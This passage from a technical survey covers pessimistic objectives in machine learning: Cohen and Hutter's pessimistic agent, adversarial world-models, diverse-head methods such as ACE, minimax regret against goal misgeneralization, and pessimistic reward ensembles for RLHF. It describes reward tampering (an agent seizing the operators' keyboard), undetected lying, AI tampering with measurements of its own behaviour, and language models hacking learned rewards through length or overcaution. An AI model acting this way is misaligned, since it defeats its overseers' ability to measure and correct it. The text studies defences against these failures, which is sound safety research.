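The bound can require extreme pessimism. If $\mu_E$ starts with a probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be one in a hundred million. A long initial period under the mentor's control would help, because it raises the probabilities of the true model and $\mu_E$ in proportion. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (posting as michaelcohen, 2020) doubts how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. A more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and might never do much better than a person. In reply, Rohin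 Shah questions whether any method that ignores what people value can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

The agent does more than copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth one half. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is. The argument that it would outperform people at complicated tasks is only informal, since the theorem guarantees no more than mentor-level performance.

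Cohen and Hutter also apply the idea to reward tampering. Suppose operators press keys to reward an agent when they are satisfied with its work. "Reward follows satisfaction" and "reward follows the keys" fit the data equally well, as the animal and the background do in the cows and camels example. An agent that maximises expected reward has a reason to try seizing the keyboard to find out which explanation is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both gives this plan no more value than it would have if reward followed satisfaction, and seizing the keyboard would not satisfy the operators. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation and do not claim that it settles the matter. In the post, Cohen guesses that preventing tampering this way takes a much lower $\beta$ than a strong guarantee against catastrophe would.

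### Training against the least favourable model

Cohen and Hutter's agent is impractical unless the world-models are very simple, partly because uncertainty is hard to measure well. Cohen (2023) worked on this problem in his doctoral thesis, using a fast Gaussian process (a model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction) that outperformed earlier fast methods on regression benchmarks.

In the 2020 post he suggested another approximation, in which an adversary replaces the minimum over world-models. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post by Cohen, turns this into a training procedure. The agent acts in the world and collects data. A second model, the adversary, learns to predict the observations and rewards in those data. Its loss may exceed that of the best available model by only a limited amount, and within that limit it learns to predict low rewards for the agent. The agent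 then trains inside the adversary's model. In symbols,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\,:\,L(\nu)\le L_{\min}+\kappa}\ V_\nu(\pi),$$

where $V_\nu(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns in world-model $\nu$, $L(\nu)$ is that model's loss on the data, and $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss available. The allowance $\kappa$ does the job of $\beta$, and the loss may include a charge for complexity.

Cohen's main example is lying. Suppose that every lie in the training data earned the lowest possible reward. The data would then fit both a model in which all lies earn that reward and a model in which only lies that people recognise do. The adversary uses the first because it predicts lower rewards. The agent can try new kinds of lies during training, including subtle ones that no person has seen, and all of them earn the lowest reward. But the argument depends on clean data. If a few lies went unnoticed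 and earned a high reward, the first model would fit slightly worse, and the adversary could use it only if $\kappa$ were large enough.

Cohen's simplest version, which does not need an adversary, addresses a puzzle that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021 about an AI system that guards a diamond. People label videos of the vault according to whether the diamond is there, and developers train a reporter on these labels. The developers want it to report the information the system itself has. But a reporter that predicts what a person would conclude from the video fits the labels just as well, and it would be wrong if thieves put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera.

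One remedy is to train many reporters and raise the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is gone. Another is to train one reporter with a small penalty for reporting that the diamond is safe. For example, suppose the training data contains 1,000 labelled videos, half with the diamond in place and half without it, and 1,000 unlabelled videos, of which 900 show the diamond in place and 100 show the thieves' photograph. The loss increases by 1 for each labelled video the reporter gets wrong and by 0.001 for each report of "safe".

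| What the reporter follows | Wrong labels | "Safe" reports, labelled | "Safe" reports, unlabelled | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system knows | 0 | 500 | 900 | 1.4 |
| What a person would conclude | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Always "gone" | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| "Gone" in every unlabelled video | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0.5 |

The penalty is far too small to outweigh the labels, so a reporter that always answers "gone" scores very badly. The penalty matters only where the labels don't determine the answer, and there it favours the reporter that follows the system's own information over the one that follows human judgement. The 100 videos of the photograph are essential because the two reporters would have the same loss without them. Nobody has to label these videos or know which ones they are.

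The last row shows the main danger. Reporting "gone" in every unlabelled video is absurd, but it has the lowest loss. A complexity penalty can exclude this rule if the labelled and unlabelled videos look alike, since the reporter would then have to memorise which is which. In this example, the extra penalty must exceed 0.9. The honest reporter may also be more complex than the one that imitates people, and if its extra penalty exceeds 0.1, it scores worse than the imitator.

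Changing the penalty scales both limits together, so no penalty will work unless the absurd rule's extra complexity is more than nine times the honest reporter's. Cohen makes the general point that the more complex the bad reporters are, the less pessimism a developer needs.

### Finding a varied set of explanations

A developer who wants to compare explanations directly has to find them first. Training several networks from different random starts usually fails because the networks all tend to learn the simplest feature. Three methods instead use unlabelled images from the new setting, where the explanations lead to different predictions.

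DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head learns to fit the labelled data, and a penalty on the unlabelled data pushes the heads apart. Simply rewarding disagreement would not be enough. Two heads that always give opposite answers disagree completely but may use the same feature. DivDis therefore penalises the mutual information between their answers,

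$$\sum_{y,y'}p(y,y')\log\frac{p(y,y')}{p(y)\,p(y')},$$

where $p(y,y')$ is the share of unlabelled images to which one head gives the answer $y$ and the other $y'$. This is zero when knowing one head's answer is no help in predicting the other's. Identical heads and opposite heads both score high. A further penalty keeps the mix of answers close to an expected one, so that a head cannot give the same label to everything.

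The developer then asks for the true labels of the images on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. With completely correlated training data, DivDis with 4 such labels outperformed two methods that fine-tuned on 128. Choosing images at random would take more labels, since the heads agree on many of them. The developer may need no new labels if a visualisation of what each head responds to shows that one uses the animal and another the grass.

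Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, derive their method, D-BAT, from a worst case. Suppose some labelling rule is right in both the old setting and the new one. The error of a model $h_1$ on the new data is then at most its largest disagreement with any rule that fits the training data:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h_1)\ \le\ \max_{h_2\text{ fits}}\ \text{disagreement}_{\text{new}}(h_1,h_2).$$

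D-BAT searches for the rule on the right. It trains $h_1$ in the ordinary way, then trains $h_2$ to fit the labels while disagreeing with $h_1$ on the unlabelled images. The penalty on each image is

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to "cow". If both give 99%, the penalty is 3.9. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.02. Training both models at once proved unstable, so Pagliardini and colleagues train them in turn.

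Both penalties implicitly assume how often the right explanations disagree. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call this the mix rate in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. With two explanations, the mix rate is the share of new examples on which their labels differ. For bird and background, it is the $m$ in the earlier worked example.

If 100 unlabelled images are half cows and half camels, with 5 of each on the wrong background, the mix rate is 10% and the true pair of explanations disagrees on 10 images. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the heads disagree on all 100. The mutual information penalty is zero when they disagree on 50, but about 0.37, more than half its maximum, for the true pair. Either penalty therefore pushes the heads away from the true pair.

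ACE makes the heads disagree on only some of the images. Both heads are trained with the ordinary loss on labelled data. In each batch of unlabelled data, ACE selects the images that the first head is already most likely to label "cow" and the second "camel", and the images most likely to get the opposite pair of answers. It treats those answers as correct labels and trains the heads to be more confident in them. It doesn't train the heads to disagree on the other images. The developer sets a minimum mix rate, which determines how many images are selected, and the number rises gradually from zero during training.

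Daniels and colleagues prove that, for two explanations, the right pair has the lowest possible ACE loss if and only if the assumed minimum rate of each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true rate. DivDis requires the two explanations to be statistically independent in the new data, and D-BAT requires them to disagree everywhere. The proofs don't guarantee that training will find the right pair, because other pairs may have an equally low loss.

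Experiments on six datasets with complete correlations matched this analysis. Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and measured how accurately the heads recovered both features.

| Method | Mix rate it assumes | Where it did well |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, minimum 10% | at least 10% | best of all at 10%, then declined |
| ACE, minimum 50% | at least 50% | best of all at 50% and above, poor below |
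| DivDis | 50% if the classes are balanced | its own best result at 50% |
| D-BAT | 100% | its own best result at 100% |

A developer may not know the mix rate of unlabelled data. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data gets clearly worse, which indicates that ACE is forcing disagreements where there are none. This method gave a strong signal on synthetic images and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they used test results to decide what counted as clearly worse.

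These methods look less attractive when some training examples do conflict. On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 70.9% for ACE with a 50% minimum, 67.7% for DivDis and 33.1% for D-BAT, compared with 51.1% for average training. Group DRO and balancing reached 87% or more in earlier studies. The set-ups differ, but the gap is large, so it makes sense to use the labels on conflicting examples when they exist.

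The three methods supply the set of explanations, but none is pessimistic in itself. The developer then picks one head or averages them all, whereas a pessimist would act on whichever head forecasts the worst outcome.

One experiment by Daniels and colleagues comes close to this. The task is to detect whether an AI system has tampered with measurements of its own behaviour to make a bad outcome look good. Tampering only hides bad outcomes, so ACE trains the heads to disagree in one direction, and the head that developers keep should predict a bad outcome wherever the two differ. Cohen proposed this rule for the diamond. In a test about a diamond in a vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing detector. In another, about generated stories, it beat the simpler methods but not the best one. The best detector learns from failed attempts at tampering, which ACE does not need.

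### Minimax regret and the search for conflicting cases

An agent that learns in a simulator can sometimes create its own conflicting cases. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study agents that learn to competently pursue the wrong goal. In one of their environments, a mouse moves through mazes where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn almost the same reward in training but lead to different places when the cheese is elsewhere.

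They compare two training objectives. The usual one maximises the average reward over the training levels (here, mazes). The other minimises the worst regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. Writing $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \Big(\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big).$$

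Suppose that following the wrong goal gives a loss of 0 in 99% of training levels and a loss of 1 in the remaining 1%. The expected loss is 0.01, which may be too small for training to ever correct, but the maximum regret is 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this contrast as two theorems. Both allow for imperfect training that only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. If the share of levels that distinguish the goals is at most $\varepsilon$, training on average reward can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level. In the example, $\varepsilon=0.01$ is enough, and the policy loses 1 in every level if all levels after deployment distinguish the goals. By contrast, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on every mixture of levels.

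The second theorem holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal, with zero regret, in every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore also on average over any mixture of levels.

Maximising regret works better here than minimising reward. If some mazes are unsolvable, every policy gets no reward in them, so an adversary that minimised reward could keep choosing those mazes and the agent would learn nothing. Regret in those mazes is zero, so an adversary that maximised regret would not favour them.

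The theorems assume an adversary that can find the worst level or one nearly as bad, and real training methods only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods in three grid-worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. One method, prioritised level replay, samples levels at random, estimates the regret in each, and trains on those with the highest regret. The other, ACCEL, also makes random edits to these levels. For comparison, they trained agents the usual way, on levels sampled at random.

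With the usual method, the mouse in the cheese-and-corner mazes learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of training levels distinguished the two goals. All the regret-based methods worked when only 1% did. In a second environment, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, the usual method worked at 1%, and the regret-based methods worked at even lower percentages. ACCEL did best when a graph algorithm calculated the true maximum reward for each level. Agents trained this way learned the right goal in all three environments, at every percentage tested above zero.

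The third environment shows what happens when the maximum reward has to be estimated. The mouse collects keys to open chests, and only the chests are rewarded. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting as many keys as possible is a good plan. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. A practical estimate of a level's maximum reward is the highest score the agent has ever had in it. But the agent rarely gets a high score by chance when there are few chests, so the estimated regret was too low in the distinguishing levels and the adversary neglected them. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than sampling levels at random.

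Minimax regret therefore works only if training can reach situations in which the goals conflict and the reward in those situations is correct. The cow and camel photographs meet neither condition. When no training levels distinguished the goals, ACCEL still worked if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. If training cannot reach any level that distinguishes the goals, the wrong goal has a maximum regret of zero, so the objective does not penalize it.

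### What the set must include and exclude

Pessimism about explanations protects against an error only if some explanation in the set exposes it. Cohen and Hutter can assume this because their collection may include every world-model that a computer can run. A network with a few heads covers far fewer explanations. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that a method built on a fixed pretrained network can use only the features that network extracts. If those features don't capture the animal's shape, no head can recover it. Heads can also disagree by using an irrelevant feature, as Daniels and colleagues acknowledge, and then the set looks varied without containing the right explanation.

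Every extra explanation also adds false alarms. If ten wrong reporters each independently report that the diamond is gone in 5% of ordinary videos, at least one of them will do so in 40% of these videos. Similarly, an agent cannot act at all if, for every action, some model in its set predicts a bad outcome. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism of this kind did more harm than good.

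In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen's example of an absurd explanation is that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Enough records of uneventful Tuesday crossings can exclude it. Supplying such evidence is one of the mentor's functions, since each harmless action the mentor takes counts against the models that predicted disaster. A penalty for complexity can also exclude it, because a model with a special rule about Tuesday ferries is more complex than the same model without one. But $\mu_E$ in Cohen and Hutter's proof also describes an ordinary world with one added disaster. Complexity distinguishes the two only if the disaster that designers fear is simpler to describe than the absurd one.

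Cohen considers it a graceful failure when an agent does too little. That is reasonable for a system that can stop and ask, but less reasonable for one steering a car. He also suggests limiting pessimism to particular questions. An agent with a dataset of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is lying and use ordinary averages for everything else. Someone then has to decide in advance which question matters and collect examples of it, much as group DRO needs someone to identify the spurious feature.

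## The case for pessimism about learned rewards

For developers of language models, the natural question to be pessimistic about is how good an answer is. To fit a reward model, they have people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and then look for the reward $r$ that best predicts the choices. They usually assume that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

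A one-point lead then means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. Developers use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average reward, or sample several answers and keep the one with the highest reward (best-of-N selection).

A reward model can learn a spurious feature just as a bird classifier can. If people usually chose the longer answer, length helps predict their choices. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) name length as a typical spurious feature. They also describe reward hacking, in which a language model trained against such a reward gives better answers at first, then repetitive or overcautious ones while the reward keeps rising.

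The error grows because training moves the answers away from those that people compared. Suppose a reward model adds one point per 100 words, and people compared answers of 100 to 300 words. Length then changes the reward by at most two points among those answers. A language model that learns to write 2,000 words gains 17 points from length over the longest of them, and no comparison in the data shows that this extra reward is wrong.

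The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on how much the model's probabilities have changed, not on whether the reward for the new answers is reliable. Pessimism instead lowers the reward where the estimate is uncertain. Miao and colleagues found across four language models and 15 datasets that answers that exploit the reward model's errors have unusual representations inside it, so they apply pessimism by penalising answers with unusual representations.

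### Rarely sampled actions

The argument for this kind of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from fixed records, such as a hospital's, and cannot try anything new. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) trace part of the agent's losses to what they call a spurious correlation, a term they use in a special sense.

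Suppose an agent estimates the success rates of two actions from records and picks the action with the higher estimate. Action A succeeds 60% of the time and appears 1,000 times in the records, so its estimate will be close to 0.60. Action B succeeds 50% of the time and appears only four times. The agent will pick B if three or four of those attempts succeeded, which has a probability of 31%. The estimate for B is right on average, but when the agent picks B, the estimate averages 0.80, which is 0.30 too high.

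The spurious correlation is this dependence between the error in an estimate and the choice the agent bases on it. The problem gets worse with more actions. If there were 100 actions like B, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one had a perfect record, so the agent would almost always pick something worse than A.

The remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus an allowance $b$ for uncertainty. If $b=1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action that appears $n$ times, A's bound is about 0.57, while B's is at most 0.50 even if all four attempts succeeded. The agent now picks A almost every time, and would still do so with 100 actions like B.

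For a single decision, the analysis by Jin and colleagues splits the agent's shortfall into three parts. Let $\mu$ be the true success rates, $\hat\mu$ the values the agent uses, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the one it picks. Then

$$\mu(a^*)-\mu(\hat a)=\underbrace{\hat\mu(\hat a)-\mu(\hat a)}_{\text{spurious correlation}}+\underbrace{\mu(a^*)-\hat\mu(a^*)}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\hat\mu(a^*)-\hat\mu(\hat a)}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

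The last part is never positive if the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates are valid lower bounds, the first part is never positive either, so the shortfall is at most the second part. When every original estimate is within $b$ of the truth, subtracting $b$ gives valid lower bounds and makes the second part at most $2b(a^*)$. This limit on the shortfall depends only on how well the records cover the best action.

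In the example, $2b(a^*)$ is 0.06 because A is the best action. If B succeeded 90% of the time, the agent would still pick A after four attempts at B and lose 0.30. It would switch to B after about ten attempts with that success rate. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can eliminate this intrinsic uncertainty.

For tasks with several steps, their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts an allowance at each one. They prove that its worst-case performance is close to the best possible when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. A less cautious agent may still do better on an ordinary problem.

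More attempts at B would remove the correlation in this example, which does not involve a feature such as length. By contrast, more comparisons in which people choose the longer answer would only increase a reward model's confidence that length matters. But optimisation exploits both kinds of error in the same way, by selecting options whose estimated value is too high.

### Reward ensembles and the formula that unites them

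A reward model trained on comparisons gives a single number, with no measure of its uncertainty. Developers therefore often train several and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the reward is unreliable. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, discuss three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ of such an ensemble, which they credit to Coste and colleagues:

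- take the mean;
- take the minimum, $\min_i r_i$ (worst-case optimisation);
- take the mean and subtract $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores (uncertainty-weighted optimisation).

They show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The expectation is over the ensemble's scores. The formula gives the value of a game in which an opponent may change the probability $p$ of each score to lower the expected reward, but has to pay for the change:

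$$\tilde r=\min_{Q}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

Suppose that two reward models give an answer 1 and 3, and that each is equally likely to be right. At $\beta=1$ the formula gives

$$-\log\frac{e^{-1}+e^{-3}}{2}\approx 1.57,$$

which is between the minimum of 1 and the mean of 2. The opponent raises the probability of the lower score from 50% to 88%. This reduces the expected reward to 1.24, and the change costs 0.33. A large $\beta$ makes changes expensive, so the result approaches the mean. As $\beta$ goes to zero, it approaches the minimum. With the sign reversed, this is the softened group DRO objective, with reward models in place of groups.

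The variance rule comes from the first two terms of a series:

$$\tilde r=\text{mean}-\frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta}+\cdots$$

If the scores are normally distributed, the remaining terms are zero and the rule is exact with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. For the scores 1 and 3, whose variance is 1, the approximation fails when $\beta$ is small.

| $\beta$ | Formula | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
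| 10 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | −3 |

In the last two rows, the variance rule gives a value below the lowest score, and no weighting of the two reward models could justify that. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the later terms. With five members, even the estimate of the variance is typically off by about 71%.

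Uncertainty does not have to lower the reward. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian formula, $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which averages over the unknown reward and gives 2.43 for the same two scores. The pessimistic version is preferable because, as in the example with actions A and B, an optimiser will select the answers the ensemble overrates.

### Pessimism without a separate reward model

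*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The method divides the comparisons into separate subsets, trains a model on each, and gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of the models gives it, after an adjustment for scale.

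Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. Taking the lower probability for each answer yields 10%, 30% and 10%, which rescale to 20%, 60% and 20%. The second answer is now the most probable, although neither model gave it the highest probability. Averaging the two models would instead give the first and second answers 35% each.

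For a finite number of prompts and answers, Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee like that of Jin and colleagues. It depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy's answers, not every possible answer. They also measured how often a trained model's answers beat the initial model's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions. With ordinary DPO, this win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, whereas with the pessimistic ensemble it rose and levelled off. The ensemble's best win rate was 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral-7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other pessimistic methods.

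Two or three members were enough, and on two of the models more members made the results worse because each had less data to learn from. The theorem requires many more members, 13 for 90% confidence even for one prompt with two possible answers. It also concerns whole answers, whereas the main experiments combined the models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time to save computation. The results therefore support the method more than the theory behind it.

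### Best-of-N selection with a penalty

Best-of-N selection is a simple test of pessimism because the language model does not change. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer each question up to 512 times, picked one answer by its reward, and checked whether it was correct. With an ordinary reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers increased.

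Their measure of uncertainty is a second network's prediction error. They train this network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the language model's own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It should do this well for typical answers and badly for unusual ones. The pessimistic score is

$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, $T$ gives the features, and $P$ is the second network's prediction of them. The table gives accuracy at the best number of answers and, after the arrow, at 512. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The second network did not train on either.

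| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy with 512 answers by almost ten points and peak accuracy by about three. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward worked best. Those results show that choosing a typical answer is better than trusting a bad reward model, but they give little evidence about how to combine caution with a useful reward model.

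Part of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000, even though it left out the required marker before the final number. The penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

The choice of features matters a lot. When Yu and colleagues had the second network predict the features of a random network instead, accuracy at 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%. Larger versions of the second network had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones but selected slightly worse answers, probably because they could also predict the features of unusual answers.

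### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

A developer can also avoid ensembles by assuming only that the available reward, called a proxy, correlates with the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes the worst case over every reward whose correlation with the proxy is $\rho$ across the situations a reference policy visits.

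Scale the rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let $P$ be the proxy. Every reward in the set then has the form

$$R=\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;U,$$

where $U$ is uncorrelated with $P$ under the reference policy. A new policy's average proxy reward is easy to measure, but $U$ could be anything. By the same argument as for the chi-square ball, the worst choice of $U$ gives policy $\pi$ an average reward of

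$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}.$$

The chi-square divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. The second square root is the part of this movement that the proxy does not account for.

Suppose a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation and has a divergence of 2. If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.46 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.7, the lower bound is −0.01, so the true reward might not rise. If the policy had made each behaviour more common in proportion to its proxy reward, its divergence would be 1 and the penalty would be zero. The true reward would then rise by at least 0.7 standard deviations at the same correlation of 0.7.

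Liu and colleagues tested this objective in five environments with five random seeds each. In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewards speed, whereas the true reward depends on commuting time. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions. The other three environments concern glucose monitoring, watering tomatoes, and a language model. For the language model, the proxy reward comes from a 70-million-parameter model and the true reward from an 8-billion-parameter one. For each environment, they tried several correlations and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen correlations ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

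Their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies from an earlier method that penalises only the distance from the reference policy, and were competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic environments, they also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Their main method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. In the language-model environment, a reward ensemble improved the true reward only slightly and had a lower worst-case reward than their method.

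The worst-case comparison favours the method trained for that measure, so the results on the 1,000 sampled rewards are more informative. The correlation also does not constrain the reward in situations the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there has no lower limit. Reward hacking is most likely in these situations, but Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories that reached them when calculating rewards, and reported separately how often this happened.

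They also tried a smaller uncertainty set, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This gave the best results when the assumption was right, and it lets developers see which weights would do the most harm. But its performance fell when the true reward depended on features missing from the proxy, which barely affected the broader method.

Keeping a policy close to its reference may even increase reward hacking in later training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model with three strengths of this restraint, then trained each version further against a reward ensemble. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking was 31 for the weakest restraint, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the strongest. They explain this by suggesting that the restraint makes answers less varied, but the variety they measured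 before the second stage was almost the same in all three versions. The evidence is weak because they tested only three settings and their explanation is unconfirmed. It also concerns closeness to a reference policy, not lower rewards for uncertain answers.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

An ensemble protects against an error only if some of its members do not make it. If every member adds two points to a long answer's score, the mean and the minimum both rise by two points, and the variance does not change. The formula that unites them also rises by two points for any $\beta$, so no setting of these rules can correct the error.

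Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging can help. If each of $J$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big).$$

With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the ensemble's average is 60% of a single member's, and adding members can't bring it below 50%. In one test on real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

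They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. High scores could mean that an answer is good, or that it is mediocre and every member of the ensemble overrates it by the same amount. The scores and the disagreement are identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answers.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes both a benefit and a limit of ensembles. If the members' errors are unbiased, the gap between the true reward from training against the ensemble and the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ members. But developers often fine-tune all the members from the same base model, so the members tend to share mistakes, which adding more members does not remove. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles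 helped more when their members already differed before fine-tuning.

Afrin and Shihab also compared rules for combining five reward models. They used each rule to choose one of 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. The chosen answer was correct 10.0% of the time with the mean, 10.8% with either the minimum or the variance rule, and 7.5% with the best single reward model. None of the differences from the mean could be distinguished from chance. The answers came from a small language model that was right only 3% of the time, so this test could easily have missed a real advantage of pessimism.

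### When every candidate scores zero

Pessimism can also fail because the possible rewards disagree too much. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies how to choose among several answers when each is either acceptable (reward 1) or not (reward 0). Its pessimistic method keeps every reward function that both fits the training data and gives reward 1 to at least one of the answers. It then scores each answer by the lowest reward that any of these functions gives it.

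Pessimism works perfectly in one example, where the possible answers to a prompt have a fixed order and all answers up to some unknown point are acceptable. If the candidates are the fourth and fifth answers and at least one is acceptable, the fourth must be. Every reward function consistent with this accepts the fourth answer, but not all of them accept the fifth, so the pessimist chooses the fourth.

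In another example, pessimism fails to identify an acceptable answer. Each prompt has two possible answers. For every prompt but one, the first answer is acceptable and the second may or may not be. For the exceptional prompt, these roles are reversed. If the training data have not revealed the exception, any new prompt could be it. Some of the remaining reward functions therefore accept only the first answer and others accept only the second, so both answers score zero. The agent with many world-models could turn to its mentor here, but the rule for choosing answers has no such fallback.

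A simple policy, picking the first answer unless the training data show the exception, is wrong on at most one prompt. The pessimist does not find this policy because it scores each answer separately, by a different worst case, much like the rule that abstains wherever two classifiers disagree.

Hanneke and colleagues avoid the problem by learning to compare answers in pairs and choosing the one with the most wins. If there are $B$ unacceptable answers and every comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable answer is right, each acceptable answer wins at least $B$ comparisons. An unacceptable answer can beat only the other $B-1$ unacceptable answers, so the winner is always acceptable.

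A softer pessimism also breaks the tie if a developer can assign probabilities to the reward functions. Suppose that functions accepting only the first answer have a total probability of 99%, and those accepting only the second have 1%. At $\beta=1$, the formula of Hahami and colleagues scores the first answer 0.98 and the second 0.006. The first answer scores higher at any $\beta$ above zero, and the two scores are equal only in the limit where the formula becomes the strict minimum.

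## Does a worst-case objective change what a large network learns?

Changing the training objective helps only if it changes the resulting model. This is in doubt for a network that interpolates, meaning that it reaches zero loss on every training example, because it then minimises both the average and the worst-group loss, whichever features it uses. Researchers disagree about whether emphasising the rare groups during training changes which interpolating solution the network reaches.

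*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases a worst-case objective does not change what a large network learns. The proof covers every method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the example losses, even if the weights change at each step. These methods include reweighting, group DRO, and average training, which weights all examples equally.

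### Why the weights drop out

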